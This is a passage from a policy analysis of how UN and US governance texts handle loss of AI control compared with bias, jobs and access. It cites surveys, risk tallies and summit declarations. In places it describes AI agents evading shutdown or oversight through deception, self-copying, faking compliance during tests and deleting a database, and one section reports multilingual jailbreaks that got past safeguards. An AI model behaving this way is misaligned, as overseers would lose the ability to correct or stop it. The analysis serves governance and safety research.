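The original concern, in its strongest form, is about everybody, not just hospitals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes AI that disempowers humanity while pursuing its own goals, probably causing extinction, and treats this as the default outcome if companies build superintelligence soon. The top row doesn't depend on that forecast, only on the definition in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If people can't regain control, they have to act before they lose it, and much of that work falls to the developer, who has the system before anybody else does.

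Bias is easier to check, because an auditor can use ordinary records to compare how well the agent serves different patients. The company can then correct the data or the model, but that doesn't always reverse the harm, since some patients may already have died. One expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) pointed to formulas that overestimate how well some groups' kidneys work, so that fewer patients in those groups get transplants.

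Retraining the clerks would do nothing about the agent, but jobs do matter for control. Saeri and colleagues describe an argument that power stays distributed partly because states and companies need people's work and consent. If AI replaces people in enough roles, strikes and boycotts lose their force. People could then lose control of their societies even if every machine followed its instructions, and retraining wouldn't prevent that.

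When loss of control is written as a digital divide, the remedy is wider access, which would put the agent into more hospitals. It would also let more countries test the agent, so the danger of losing control could grow or shrink depending on the kind of access they get.

Human oversight is the closest substitute for loss of control, but oversight can fail in two different ways. A supervisor may trust the agent too much and never press the stop button, or may press it and find that nothing happens. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) puts loss of meaningful human control in a category about people's relationship with AI, alongside overreliance and loss of skills, and puts the technical risks of agents in another category. A hospital that follows good advice on complacent supervisors could still be unprepared for an agent that locks them out.

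### Which risks do American policy documents mention?

Two studies tally the risks that American policy documents mention. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares the reports of 18 state AI study committees with research papers. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents from 2020 to January 2026, some in force and others only proposed. Both use the 24 types of risk in *The AI risk repository* (2024), an MIT database.

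| Risk | Research papers | State committee reports | Federal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals | 48% | 0% | 6% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% | 18% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 33% | 5% | 9% |
| Unfair discrimination | 63% | 61% | 13% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 41% | 44% | 5% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 41% | 16% | 3% |

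No state committee mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, although almost half the papers did. The committees mentioned discrimination and jobs about as often as the papers. But they also neglected concentrated power, and only 16 per cent of them mentioned environmental harm, against 38 per cent of the papers. They would probably have written more about both if they had been replacing catastrophic risk with social justice.

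Eleven of the 18 committees wanted to strengthen their state's economy, ten wanted to improve government services with AI, and the reports discussed benefits in more depth than risks. No UN negotiation or G77 majority was involved, so officials can evidently leave out loss of control without either.

The federal documents are better evidence against the idea that development concerns displace loss of control, because they give little attention to either. AI pursuing its own goals appears in 38 documents and inequality and worse jobs in 36, compared with 332 for security weaknesses in AI systems, the most common risk. Hung and colleagues found clear governance measures in ten of the 38 and seven of the 36. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which maps a wider collection of about 1,000 documents, also lists two development concerns, concentrated power and environmental harm, among the five least covered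 risks.

Coverage of AI agents may be especially weak. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* compared existing frameworks, including the OECD's principles, and found that only those written specifically for agents covered them well.

### What the counts can't show

The count of zero for the state committees shows that none explicitly presented loss of control as a risk, but some proposed measures that might help with it. Migineishvili and colleagues counted a risk only when a report explicitly presented it as one. "There is a risk that individual data is leaked" counted, but "data privacy is important" didn't. Georgia, New Jersey and Washington all recommended human oversight, which didn't count as addressing loss of control under this rule.

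The comparison is also uneven, as the researchers acknowledge. The papers came from a collection of works that classify AI risks, so they would be expected to list many risks. Even so, the average work in *The AI risk repository* covered only 67 per cent of its seven broad areas. The committee reports ran from 5 to 100 pages. There were only 18 of them, so the 5 per cent that mentioned loss of human agency is a single report.

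An AI model read the federal documents. The team chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on just six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, maintains the collection. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the model tends to give too much credit to documents with general language about governance. Its *AI Governance Map* also warns that the model misinterpreted the category "governance failure", which ranks second in the federal count.

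The 24 risk categories also overlap. The hospital agent could belong under AI pursuing its own goals, dangerous capabilities or loss of human agency, so a low score in one category may miss attention recorded under another. No category covers the gap between countries in access to AI (the nearest is concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits), so these studies can't measure how often development language about the AI divide replaces discussion of anything else. The studies also cover mostly American texts and predate the incident at Hugging Face.

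### How do experts rank losing control against losing jobs?

In the MIT survey described earlier, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about the same 24 risks between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts estimated how much harm each risk would cause by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and how much it would cause if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

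The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals at about 17 per cent on the current course and 9 per cent with precautions. The figure for inequality and unemployment with precautions was slightly higher, at 11 per cent. The experts placed neither risk among the five most severe on the current course.

A gap of two points is too small to support much of an argument, because the researchers' margins of uncertainty for the five most severe risks are roughly ten points wide. Precautions lowered the risk from AI pursuing its own goals by about eight points, one of the largest falls in the study. Inequality was not among the risks that fell most, and one expert called it "deeply entrenched in economic and social systems". The difference could mean that work on control would achieve more than work on inequality, but a risk that starts higher also has further to fall,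 and the researchers say they can't separate the two explanations with their data.

There are several reasons not to treat the survey as a contest between the two concerns:

- Experts rated only the risks they knew about. Of the 272, 125 claimed expertise on AI pursuing its own goals and 66 on inequality and jobs, so the two figures come from different groups, with some overlap.
- The highest risk on the list, dangerous capabilities, had a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophe on the current course. It includes deception and systems that copy themselves, so part of what people fear about loss of control counted there.
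- Because 100 billion dollars in damage already counts as a catastrophe, a deep recession and human extinction could get the same score.
- Among the experts whose region is known, two were from Africa and three from Latin America and the Caribbean.

The countries that have argued hardest for a development agenda were barely represented in the ranking. A larger African group might have ranked jobs higher, but it might also have ranked loss of control higher, since non-Western experts were more worried about it than Western experts in the UN's 2024 survey.

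### Can "human oversight" cover the whole concern?

The most obvious omission from the rewritten versions is the idea that a system may resist correction. Defenders of the UN's usual wording can reasonably reply that "human oversight" is broad enough to include it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* quotes a definition of loss of control as situations where human oversight "fails to adequately constrain" an autonomous, general-purpose AI. Under that definition, a duty to keep oversight effective is a duty to prevent loss of control. The OECD's provision on overriding AI systems shows that governments can write something close to such a duty.

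The wording also avoids the question of whether AI has goals of its own, which governments don't need to settle. A health ministry can require a working stop button either way. Two experts in the Delphi study disagreed on the question. One thought that AI has no goals of its own and that harm comes from "human values imprinted into the model". The other replied with the example of a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working through its own list of tasks, and thought that, for practical purposes, the agent has a goal that conflicts with a human one.

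So the phrase can cover the case, but officials often use it more narrowly, to discuss where a person should be involved. Georgia's committee recommended keeping a "human-in-the-loop" or on the loop in sensitive sectors, and Oregon's wanted a framework for deciding which uses need one. Neither recommendation deals with what happens if the system ignores that person.

A drafter could fix this with one sentence that requires oversight to work even on a system that behaves as though it were trying to avoid it, and asks developers for evidence that the oversight works. The sentence should also cover disruption. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* points out that enough disruption can cause people to lose control without an AI gaining it. An agent that only jammed the hospitals' ordering system would leave the staff just as helpless.

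### Acting before anyone sees the harm

Policies on bias and jobs can start from harm that somebody has measured. With an agent that people can't stop, it may be too late to act once the harm has been measured. Unlike a typical bias law, a California bill cited by Druzin and colleagues was meant to reduce the risk of catastrophe from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

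But development language has its own tradition of calling for early action. In the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective precautions against possible serious or irreversible damage. A diplomat could apply that principle to AI without mentioning superintelligence. Some of the state committees also wanted early checks. Texas proposed compulsory risk assessments for high-risk uses of AI, and Illinois wanted initial assessments followed by regular ones.

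A hospital that assesses the agent for bias before using it will compare its performance across groups of patients. It has no reason to check whether an agent that obeys an order to stop has noticed the test and is hiding this. By the time the hospital assesses the agent, the developer has already trained it and run it internally, so even an early deadline for assessment can come too late if it applies only to the hospital.

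### Duties on a few companies

Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a text about loss of control would naturally address them. Texts that describe the risk as lost jobs or a digital divide spread the work among employers, ministries and donors. One of the main remedies in the state reports was AI literacy for schoolchildren, workers and the public. That may help people notice a false answer, but no amount of training would enable a pharmacist to stop the hospital agent.

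The Delphi panel held developers and governments more responsible than the members of the public affected by AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, it usually gave the public a 2 or 3. It gave developers of general-purpose AI a 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored about as high. Saeri and colleagues add that a company that slows down for safety bears the cost itself while everyone else shares the benefit, so they doubt voluntary action will be enough.

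These ratings also support the best argument for rewriting loss of control as bias, jobs or a digital divide. If developers are responsible for discrimination and inequality too, a text about bias can regulate them as firmly as a text about control. The Global Digital Justice Forum, for example, asked for binding duties on developers without mentioning loss of control.

The specialised part of those duties might still go missing. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) collected safety measures from 13 documents, some of which attach each measure to a named risk. One of these documents lists a system for validating alignment under the risk of AI pursuing its own goals. A regulator who looked up only discrimination and jobs could easily miss it. But about 30 per cent of the measures were for governance and oversight, including general risk management, which is useful whichever risk is named.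 Rewriting loss of control as bias, jobs or a digital divide would probably leave a regulator with many of the general measures but fewer of the tests designed for a deceptive system.

### When wider access adds to the danger

A report that describes loss of control as a digital divide counts wider access as success and leaves out its risks. For the hospital agent, wider access could mean more copies in places with fewer people able to supervise them. An expert in the Delphi study warned that once AI with dangerous capabilities spreads, "containment becomes infeasible".

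Keeping AI in a few hands is dangerous too. The panel put the chance of a catastrophe from concentrated power at 18 per cent on the current course and 11 per cent with precautions. Both figures are slightly higher than those for a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals. A country denied access to the technology also can't check what its suppliers tell it, as Pakistan argued in Geneva.

Much of the conflict comes from using the word "access" for several things. A hospital that rents the agent over the internet has access, but the supplier can still withdraw it. A hospital that downloads the model is more independent, but the supplier can no longer recall it. A government laboratory that may test the agent before any hospital buys it has a third kind of access, which adds another inspector and very little danger.

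If negotiators promise "equitable access" without saying which kind, whoever carries out the promise will choose. A health ministry worried about the agent would benefit more from the right to test it and have it withdrawn than from having its own copy that nobody at the ministry could inspect.

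## What does development language gain?

A ministry can't use a right to test AI agents unless someone on its staff knows how, and training that person is ordinary capacity-building. So development language can serve safety, though it can also leave it out. Its defenders can say that it describes harm already happening, draws attention to faults that frontier researchers overlook, gets governments to agree, and directs money to skills that any global safety rule would need.

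### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

In *AI and the falling sky*, the bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) give a careful version of the complaint that talk of existential risk draws attention away from people AI is hurting now. Their argument has three parts.

Nobody can calculate the odds of an AI catastrophe, because there is no record of past ones. People can easily give too much weight to a danger that is dramatic and impossible to measure.

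Many of the people raising the alarm run AI companies, which gives them a conflict of interest when they lead the public debate on ethics. Others belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Jecker and colleagues object that its members are mostly Western and too alike to speak for humanity.

Meanwhile, bias, false information and threats to privacy get less attention, and they harm disadvantaged people most. In one preliminary study, GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. Some people are missing from the data. In 2018, an average American household could generate a data point every six seconds, while an average household in Mozambique, where about 90 per cent of people lacked internet access, generated none.

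Jecker and colleagues ask for a "wide-angle lens" that takes existential risk seriously alongside nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and AI's present harms. In 2023, the editors of *Nature* more bluntly told people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editors.

The point about interests is a reason to check what company leaders say, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Mozambique's own deputy foreign minister had warned the Security Council about uncontrollable AI. Researchers can test the claim about lost attention, but Jecker and colleagues didn't measure that loss.

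*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the answers. Participants then rated dangers and benefits of AI.

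The table shows how reading about existential risk changed people's ratings.

| What people rated | First measurement | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant after correction |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant after correction | +0.07, no clear effect |
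| Impact of immediate harm, if it happened (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline after correction | +0.11, no clear effect |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many will produce some striking results by chance. The last row is the only sign of distraction, and it disappeared in the larger third experiment, where people also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

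This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make Americans and Britons stop caring about bias or jobs. It is weaker evidence about governments. A reader can worry about two risks at once, but the organisers in Geneva had only four thematic sessions, and money a donor spends on one risk can't go to the other. Hoes was careful to tell the University of Zurich that debate about long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

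For UN texts, it would matter more whether talk of bias and jobs makes people less worried about losing control of AI. The article concentrates on the reverse effect, but one group read only about immediate harms and the data are public, so researchers could test for this one.

Campaigners have a more practical reason to emphasize present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when people hear about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. This supports using part of the development vocabulary, but it doesn't show that voters care about unequal computing power.

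The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harm is therefore weak as it stands, but the case for acting on present harm does not depend on it. A patient who gets worse medical advice because of her race is entitled to her government's help whether or not anyone is talking about extinction.

### Unsafe answers in other languages

In a passage on the AI divide, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that models produce unsafe outputs more readily in "low-resourced" languages than in English. These languages have little machine-readable text to train on, and some have tens of millions of speakers. The panel added that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a mobile money scam in East Africa.

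The panel cited *All Languages Matter* (2023), which introduced a test covering 14 safety issues in ten languages. All four models tested were much less safe outside English. They were least safe in Bengali, Hindi and Japanese, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2024), a later account of the same experiments. Because Japan is wealthy, the Japanese result suggests that the problem is linked more to training data than to national wealth. Adding a simple prompt cut ChatGPT's share of unsafe answers in languages other than English from 19.1 to 9.7 per cent.

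Other researchers found larger gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts a 2023 study in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into low-resource languages. The rate at which the requests got past a leading model's safeguards rose from under 1 per cent to 79 per cent. Ordinary users who mean no harm are exposed too. *Multilingual jailbreak challenges in large language models* reports that people asking questions in a low-resource language were about three times as likely to meet harmful content as those using a high-resource one.

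*The Language Barrier* (2024) reports that extra safety training in lower-resource languages brought little improvement, which suggests that the cause lies in the earlier stage when a model learns from huge quantities of text. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that when models were given harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, in most cases less than 10 per cent of the internal signal associated with refusing in English was present. The models appeared to represent what the requests meant without connecting that meaning to refusal.

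Models can also be too cautious. *IndicSafe* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) compared model safety across 12 South Asian languages spoken by more than 1.2 billion people. Safety judgements on the same prompt agreed across languages only 12.8 per cent of the time. Some models refused harmless requests, while others let unsafe answers through.

The best objection is that the most alarming numbers are old. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, found that single harmful questions in four African languages mostly succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time with later commercial models, compared with 83 per cent for Swahili with a 2023 model. The 79 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable description of today's best systems.

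The gap hasn't closed everywhere, though. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, reviewed 50 studies and concluded that it persists, with few safety tests available for African languages. In one of their examples, a small model answering in Hausa recommended toxic local products as safe for people. Anyone can download that model, and a government with little money might well adapt one like it for its own use. The evidence from inside models is harder to interpret, because we can't tell from a weak refusal signal how often users received a harmful answer.

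Computer scientists made these discoveries, several of them while studying deliberate attacks, but the subject was neglected. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, by Yong, Ermis and colleagues, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field's concentration on English was growing. Development language can help because an official whose job is to ask which countries are missing out has a standing reason to ask for such tests. The UN panel also included the results in a report that governments read.

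These experiments mostly concern answers to questions, so they don't show that people are losing control of AI agents. Safety researchers and development officials should both want a follow-up experiment that tests whether an agent obeys an order to stop as reliably in Amharic as in English.

### What the votes show

Between March 2024 and August 2025 the General Assembly adopted four texts on AI without a vote: the American-drafted resolution, the Chinese-led one, the Global Digital Compact, and the resolution that set up the scientific panel and the Dialogue.

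The United States let the AI text pass, though it was evidently willing to stand alone. At the same meeting, it cast the only vote against a routine resolution on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the G77 welcomed the AI text as a foundation for cooperation. The European Union praised the panel's scientific independence and said the new bodies would build countries' capacity, especially in the developing world.

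Six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote on appointing the panel's 40 members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia, China and many developing countries, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The reasons given for not supporting the list had little to do with which risks the panel would study:

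- **The United States** called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It told the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to regulate or stifle technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition.
- **Ukraine** abstained because of one expert, nominated by Russia, who it said had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a state-owned bank.
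- **Paraguay**, which voted no, and **Tunisia**, which abstained, have no explanation in United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

The supporters wanted different things from the panel. China asked it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Britain stressed independence and scientific rigour, and asked the members to publish their rules for handling evidence and disagreement. The mandate was broad enough for governments to vote for the panel despite these different priorities.

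So development language is at least compatible with very wide support, but it is harder to show that it produced that support. The four earlier texts also imposed few burdens and were not binding, which makes agreement easier on any subject. The Assembly has never voted on a text about losing control of AI, so there is nothing to compare them with. The 117 votes are imperfect evidence of wide support, since 72 of the 193 members didn't vote. And the panel's development mandate did not prevent the American objection.

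Development language did help to assemble a majority that could go ahead anyway. In September 2026, the scientists that majority had appointed published their brief on loss of control, the UN's most direct warning on the subject. A proposal for a panel only on loss of control might also have passed, but the former presidents' campaign on AGI had asked for something close to that and found no group of states to sponsor it.

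### Who would do the testing?

If governments agreed that no company may release a frontier agent until independent testers have tried to make it evade a shutdown, someone would have to run the tests and recognise a system that was only pretending to comply. According to the panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models, and institutions able to do so independently "remain embryonic".

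One can object that only a few companies train frontier models, so a few well-staffed institutes could test them for everyone. Countries without a nuclear industry rely on the IAEA in this way. Spreading a small number of specialists across 190 national institutes could even make the hardest tests worse.

That objection is right for shutdown tests on a new frontier agent. It is weaker for unsafe answers in Hausa, because finding them takes Hausa speakers who know the local products. It is also weaker for models that anyone can download, since further training can weaken their safeguards and the original developer can't see who is using them. A global system would probably need a few laboratories for the hardest work and many modest ones to monitor models after release. The panel's suggestions fit this, since they include both regional and national safety institutes.

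"Capacity-building" covers all of this and a good deal else. Most of the measures in the table come from the panel's report.

| What the money buys | How it helps adoption | How it helps evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Computing credits and cheaper access to models | Local firms can build products | Only if recipients may run safety tests and publish the results |
| AI literacy | More people use AI, and use it better | People notice some false answers |
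| Joint doctorates and residencies | Companies can hire local experts | Regulators benefit if they can afford to hire them too |
| Test sets in local languages | Developers can improve their products | Auditors can measure unsafe answers |
| Temporary technical placements for regulators | Officials buy AI more wisely | Officials can question a developer's claims |
| A safety institute | Little direct help | This is its main purpose |

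AI adoption is worth funding. AI has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and it prevented blindness because an existing network of clinics could treat the people it identified. But listing adoption and safety under the same heading in a UN budget doesn't turn adoption money into safety money. A grant pays for evaluation when it lets someone test a system before people depend on it and a bad result can stop or change the purchase.

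Without intervention, the money will probably go mostly towards adoption. A company may gain customers by giving away computing credits, but it has little to gain from training officials who might reject its product. Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta of Digital Futures Lab, writing for the Global Network Initiative, criticise the UN for a "techno-developmentalist" assumption that more access to AI is good in itself. In their view, this hides the questions of who profits and whether AI works in development projects. They want the Dialogue to help regulators and campaigners with disclosure rules, incident reporting and standards for government purchasing.

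Purchasing standards look especially promising because they don't require a treaty. A health ministry, or several buying together, could refuse to sign a contract for an AI agent until an outside tester had checked that staff can stop it. A small country has little bargaining power on its own, so a regional fund for joint testing might do more for it than the same money spent on national AI strategies.

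### Can ordinary harms add up to a catastrophe?

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) disputes the distraction debate's assumption that present harms and catastrophic risks are separate subjects. It uses the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a risk factor, something that wouldn't itself destroy humanity's future but makes a catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond. A war between great powers is the usual example, since it could lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

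They suggest that AI may already act as a risk factor, even without superintelligence, by shifting power and damaging the information people rely on. In one example, American and Chinese leaders come to see AI as a race. They then cooperate less on other dangers, have more reason to skip safety precautions, and run a higher risk of armed conflict. Jecker and colleagues describe a similar path, in which false claims about climate change or disease weaken the response to these threats.

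If this is right, a UN text on disinformation or concentrated power is partly about catastrophe, even if its drafters never use the word.

The evidence is thin so far. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen present their argument as a hypothesis, and the UN panel lists the same question among its evidence gaps. The panel wrote that researchers have snapshots of particular harms but not "the cumulative trajectory", and that they poorly understand how effects on individuals become effects on whole societies. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential and immediate risks as distinct, but that is evidence about how people sort risks, which may still be connected.

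The idea also needs a limit, because almost any harm weakens a society a little. Racing could plausibly lead to loss of control fairly directly, and so could concentrated power, if it leaves a few executives free to ignore regulators. Disinformation would act less directly, by leaving voters and governments unable to agree on what is happening. A hiring program that rejects qualified women should be fixed because it is unjust, even though a path from it to the end of civilisation is hard to trace.

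So accumulated harm connects the development agenda to catastrophe mainly through the parts about power, rivalry and public information. Even in those parts, the remedies for accumulated harm and for catastrophe differ. Reducing rivalry between states would give companies more time to make agents controllable, but someone would still have to do the engineering.

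## Which safety measures have won international backing, and did the wording decide it?

By December 2026 the UN General Assembly had agreed, without a vote, that scientists should study the dangers of AI and that poorer countries should get help with the technology. Smaller groups of countries had promised to test the most capable models and share what they learned. No international agreement required a licence to build frontier AI, limited the computing power a company could use to train it, or gave inspectors a right to check.

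The measures with the widest support are mostly written in development language, but they also cost little and restrict nobody, which might explain their popularity just as well as the wording.

### Who has agreed to what

Governments made their most specific promises about frontier AI at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to promote outside evaluation of dangerous models and work out thresholds for severe risk. In the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), leaders of ten countries and the EU backed joint safety research, much of which falls to safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models.

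In 2023, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers under the Hiroshima Process. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the OECD runs a reporting framework in which developers disclose how they follow the code.

| Measure | Backing | Main text | Does it bind? | Who pays | Done by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | UN-wide | Resolution 79/325 | Governments needn't act on the findings | The UN, three governments and a foundation | A report, and a brief on loss of control |
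| Capacity-building | UN-wide | Resolution 78/311; Global Digital Compact | No | Mostly voluntary donors | Hundreds of UN projects, but no agreed money for a global fund as of July 2026 |
| Child protection | UN-wide in general; the G7 on AI | Convention on the Rights of the Child; G7 declaration of 2026 | The Convention does, but it dates from 1989; the declaration doesn't | Governments and companies | Promises on chatbots and AI-made abuse images |
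| Incident reporting | Some states | OECD framework; Hiroshima reporting framework | No | OECD members and the companies that report | A public monitor and voluntary disclosures |
| Independent evaluation | Some states | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No | Governments that have institutes | American testing agreements with five developers |
| Safety institutes | Some states | Seoul Statement of Intent | No | Each government funds its own | A network, still active in March 2026 |
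| Risk thresholds | Some states, in 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | No | Companies, for thresholds of their own | No thresholds agreed by governments |
| Red lines | None worldwide | The EU's AI Act bans some practices | Only in the EU | European regulators | A campaign for a global agreement by the end of 2026 |
| Licensing, compute limits, verification | None | None | No | Nobody | Proposals only |

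The UN-wide measures are not firmly established. According to Brookings, the scientific panel has a three-year mandate, and the Global Dialogue is authorized to meet only once more. The UN's work on children and AI is at an early stage, since António Guterres did not propose an AI Child Safety Pledge until July 2026.

Some of the firmest action on testing and reporting has happened inside the United States, without an international text. In May 2026 the American government's AI testing centre announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, as it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release, and ruled out mandatory licensing. California has its own law on reporting incidents. Brookings reports that the Trump administration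 also put a hold on the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, and that many of America's partners then wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models. A government that rejects international control can evidently still restrict AI by itself, without giving other countries a say.

The main treaty that gives governments duties about AI comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. It binds only those that ratify it, and needed five ratifications to enter into force. Parties must manage the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and consider banning uses incompatible with them. They may decide how to apply these duties to private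 companies. The convention exempts national security and most research on systems that are not yet available for use. To apply it to a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, a lawyer would first have to argue that OpenAI's internal tests themselves threatened human rights.

### What a limit on computing power would involve

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals for the measures in the last row of the table. Most of the proposals start from the amount of computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. More computation tends to produce a more capable model. Computation is also fairly easy to monitor, because the chips it requires are physical goods from a small number of suppliers.

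The proposed thresholds for regulation range from 10²¹ FLOP of training compute to 10²⁵, ten thousand times more. The lowest would have covered GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 using about 3 × 10²³ FLOP and which hardly anyone now considers dangerous. Some proposals add a higher threshold above which only an international laboratory could train models, and a still higher one above which nobody could. The EU's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ FLOP, but only to decide which models face extra duties, and it does not limit how large a model a company may train.

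Any such threshold goes out of date because better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation. Two researchers propose revising it every couple of months, much faster than governments usually amend a treaty.

A threshold also only identifies which models need closer inspection, and inspectors don't yet have reliable tests. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluations can't certify a system as safe. Scholefield and colleagues would nonetheless give a network of safety institutes the authority to audit models and companies, and to pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Today those institutes mostly test by agreement and give advice. Giving them the power to inspect companies and halt development would go far beyond anything in the Seoul texts.

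### From safety to action to impact

Britain held the first of the international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The UN doesn't run them, and each host largely chooses the name, guest list and agenda. Governments at all four summits adopted voluntary texts.

| Summit | Who signed the main text | United States | China | Loss of control | Development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, AI Safety Summit, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Named as a possible source of catastrophic harm | One paragraph on the digital divide and capacity-building |
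| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Described in detail | One of three main sections |
| Paris, AI Action Summit, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | Absent | The first priority |
| New Delhi, AI Impact Summit, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations at first | Yes | Yes | Absent | The main subject |

In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), governments warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Eleven of the signatories belong to the G77, including Brazil, India, Kenya and Nigeria. So these developing countries were willing to sign a warning about control, at least in a text that also promised them help with capacity-building.

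The ministers in Seoul went into more detail, writing that a model could pose severe risks if it was able or inclined to "evade human oversight", for example by deceiving people, getting around safeguards or copying itself without permission. They wanted proposals on thresholds ready before the next summit. Chinese officials attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the agreements, according to MLex (2024).

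Companies also made promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) lists 16 that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, including OpenAI, Google, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI. They agreed to publish plans for managing severe risks and to set their own risk thresholds. In an extreme case, they would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

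In their statement, participants in the next summit, the AI Action Summit (2025), commended the two earlier meetings and said they would "note the voluntary commitments launched there", but they set no thresholds and did not mention the proposals that ministers had wanted to consider. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* says discussion of risk was "excised" from the meeting. Organisations hastily arranged their own sessions on security threats and company safety plans in hotels around the city. RUSI, a British defence and security institute, wanted more attention to risk, but its description of the programme fits the statement.

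The New Delhi declaration omitted even the earlier commitments. The full text, reprinted in *AI Impact Summit 2026* (Bhavsar, 2026), uses the word "voluntary" ten times. Its section on secure and trusted AI recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and a shared online collection of tools and benchmarks, but does not mention loss of control or thresholds. The next summit, in Geneva in June 2027, has the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027*.

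### Which commitments survived?

The *International AI Safety Report* has lasted best. Leaders at Bletchley asked for it, scientists presented an interim version in Seoul, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. Staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and from Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat. More than 30 countries and organisations, including China and the UN, nominated experts to advise on the second edition, but Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. The United States commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. Bengio presented the report in New Delhi, but the declaration adopted there doesn't mention it, and governments have no obligation to act on it.

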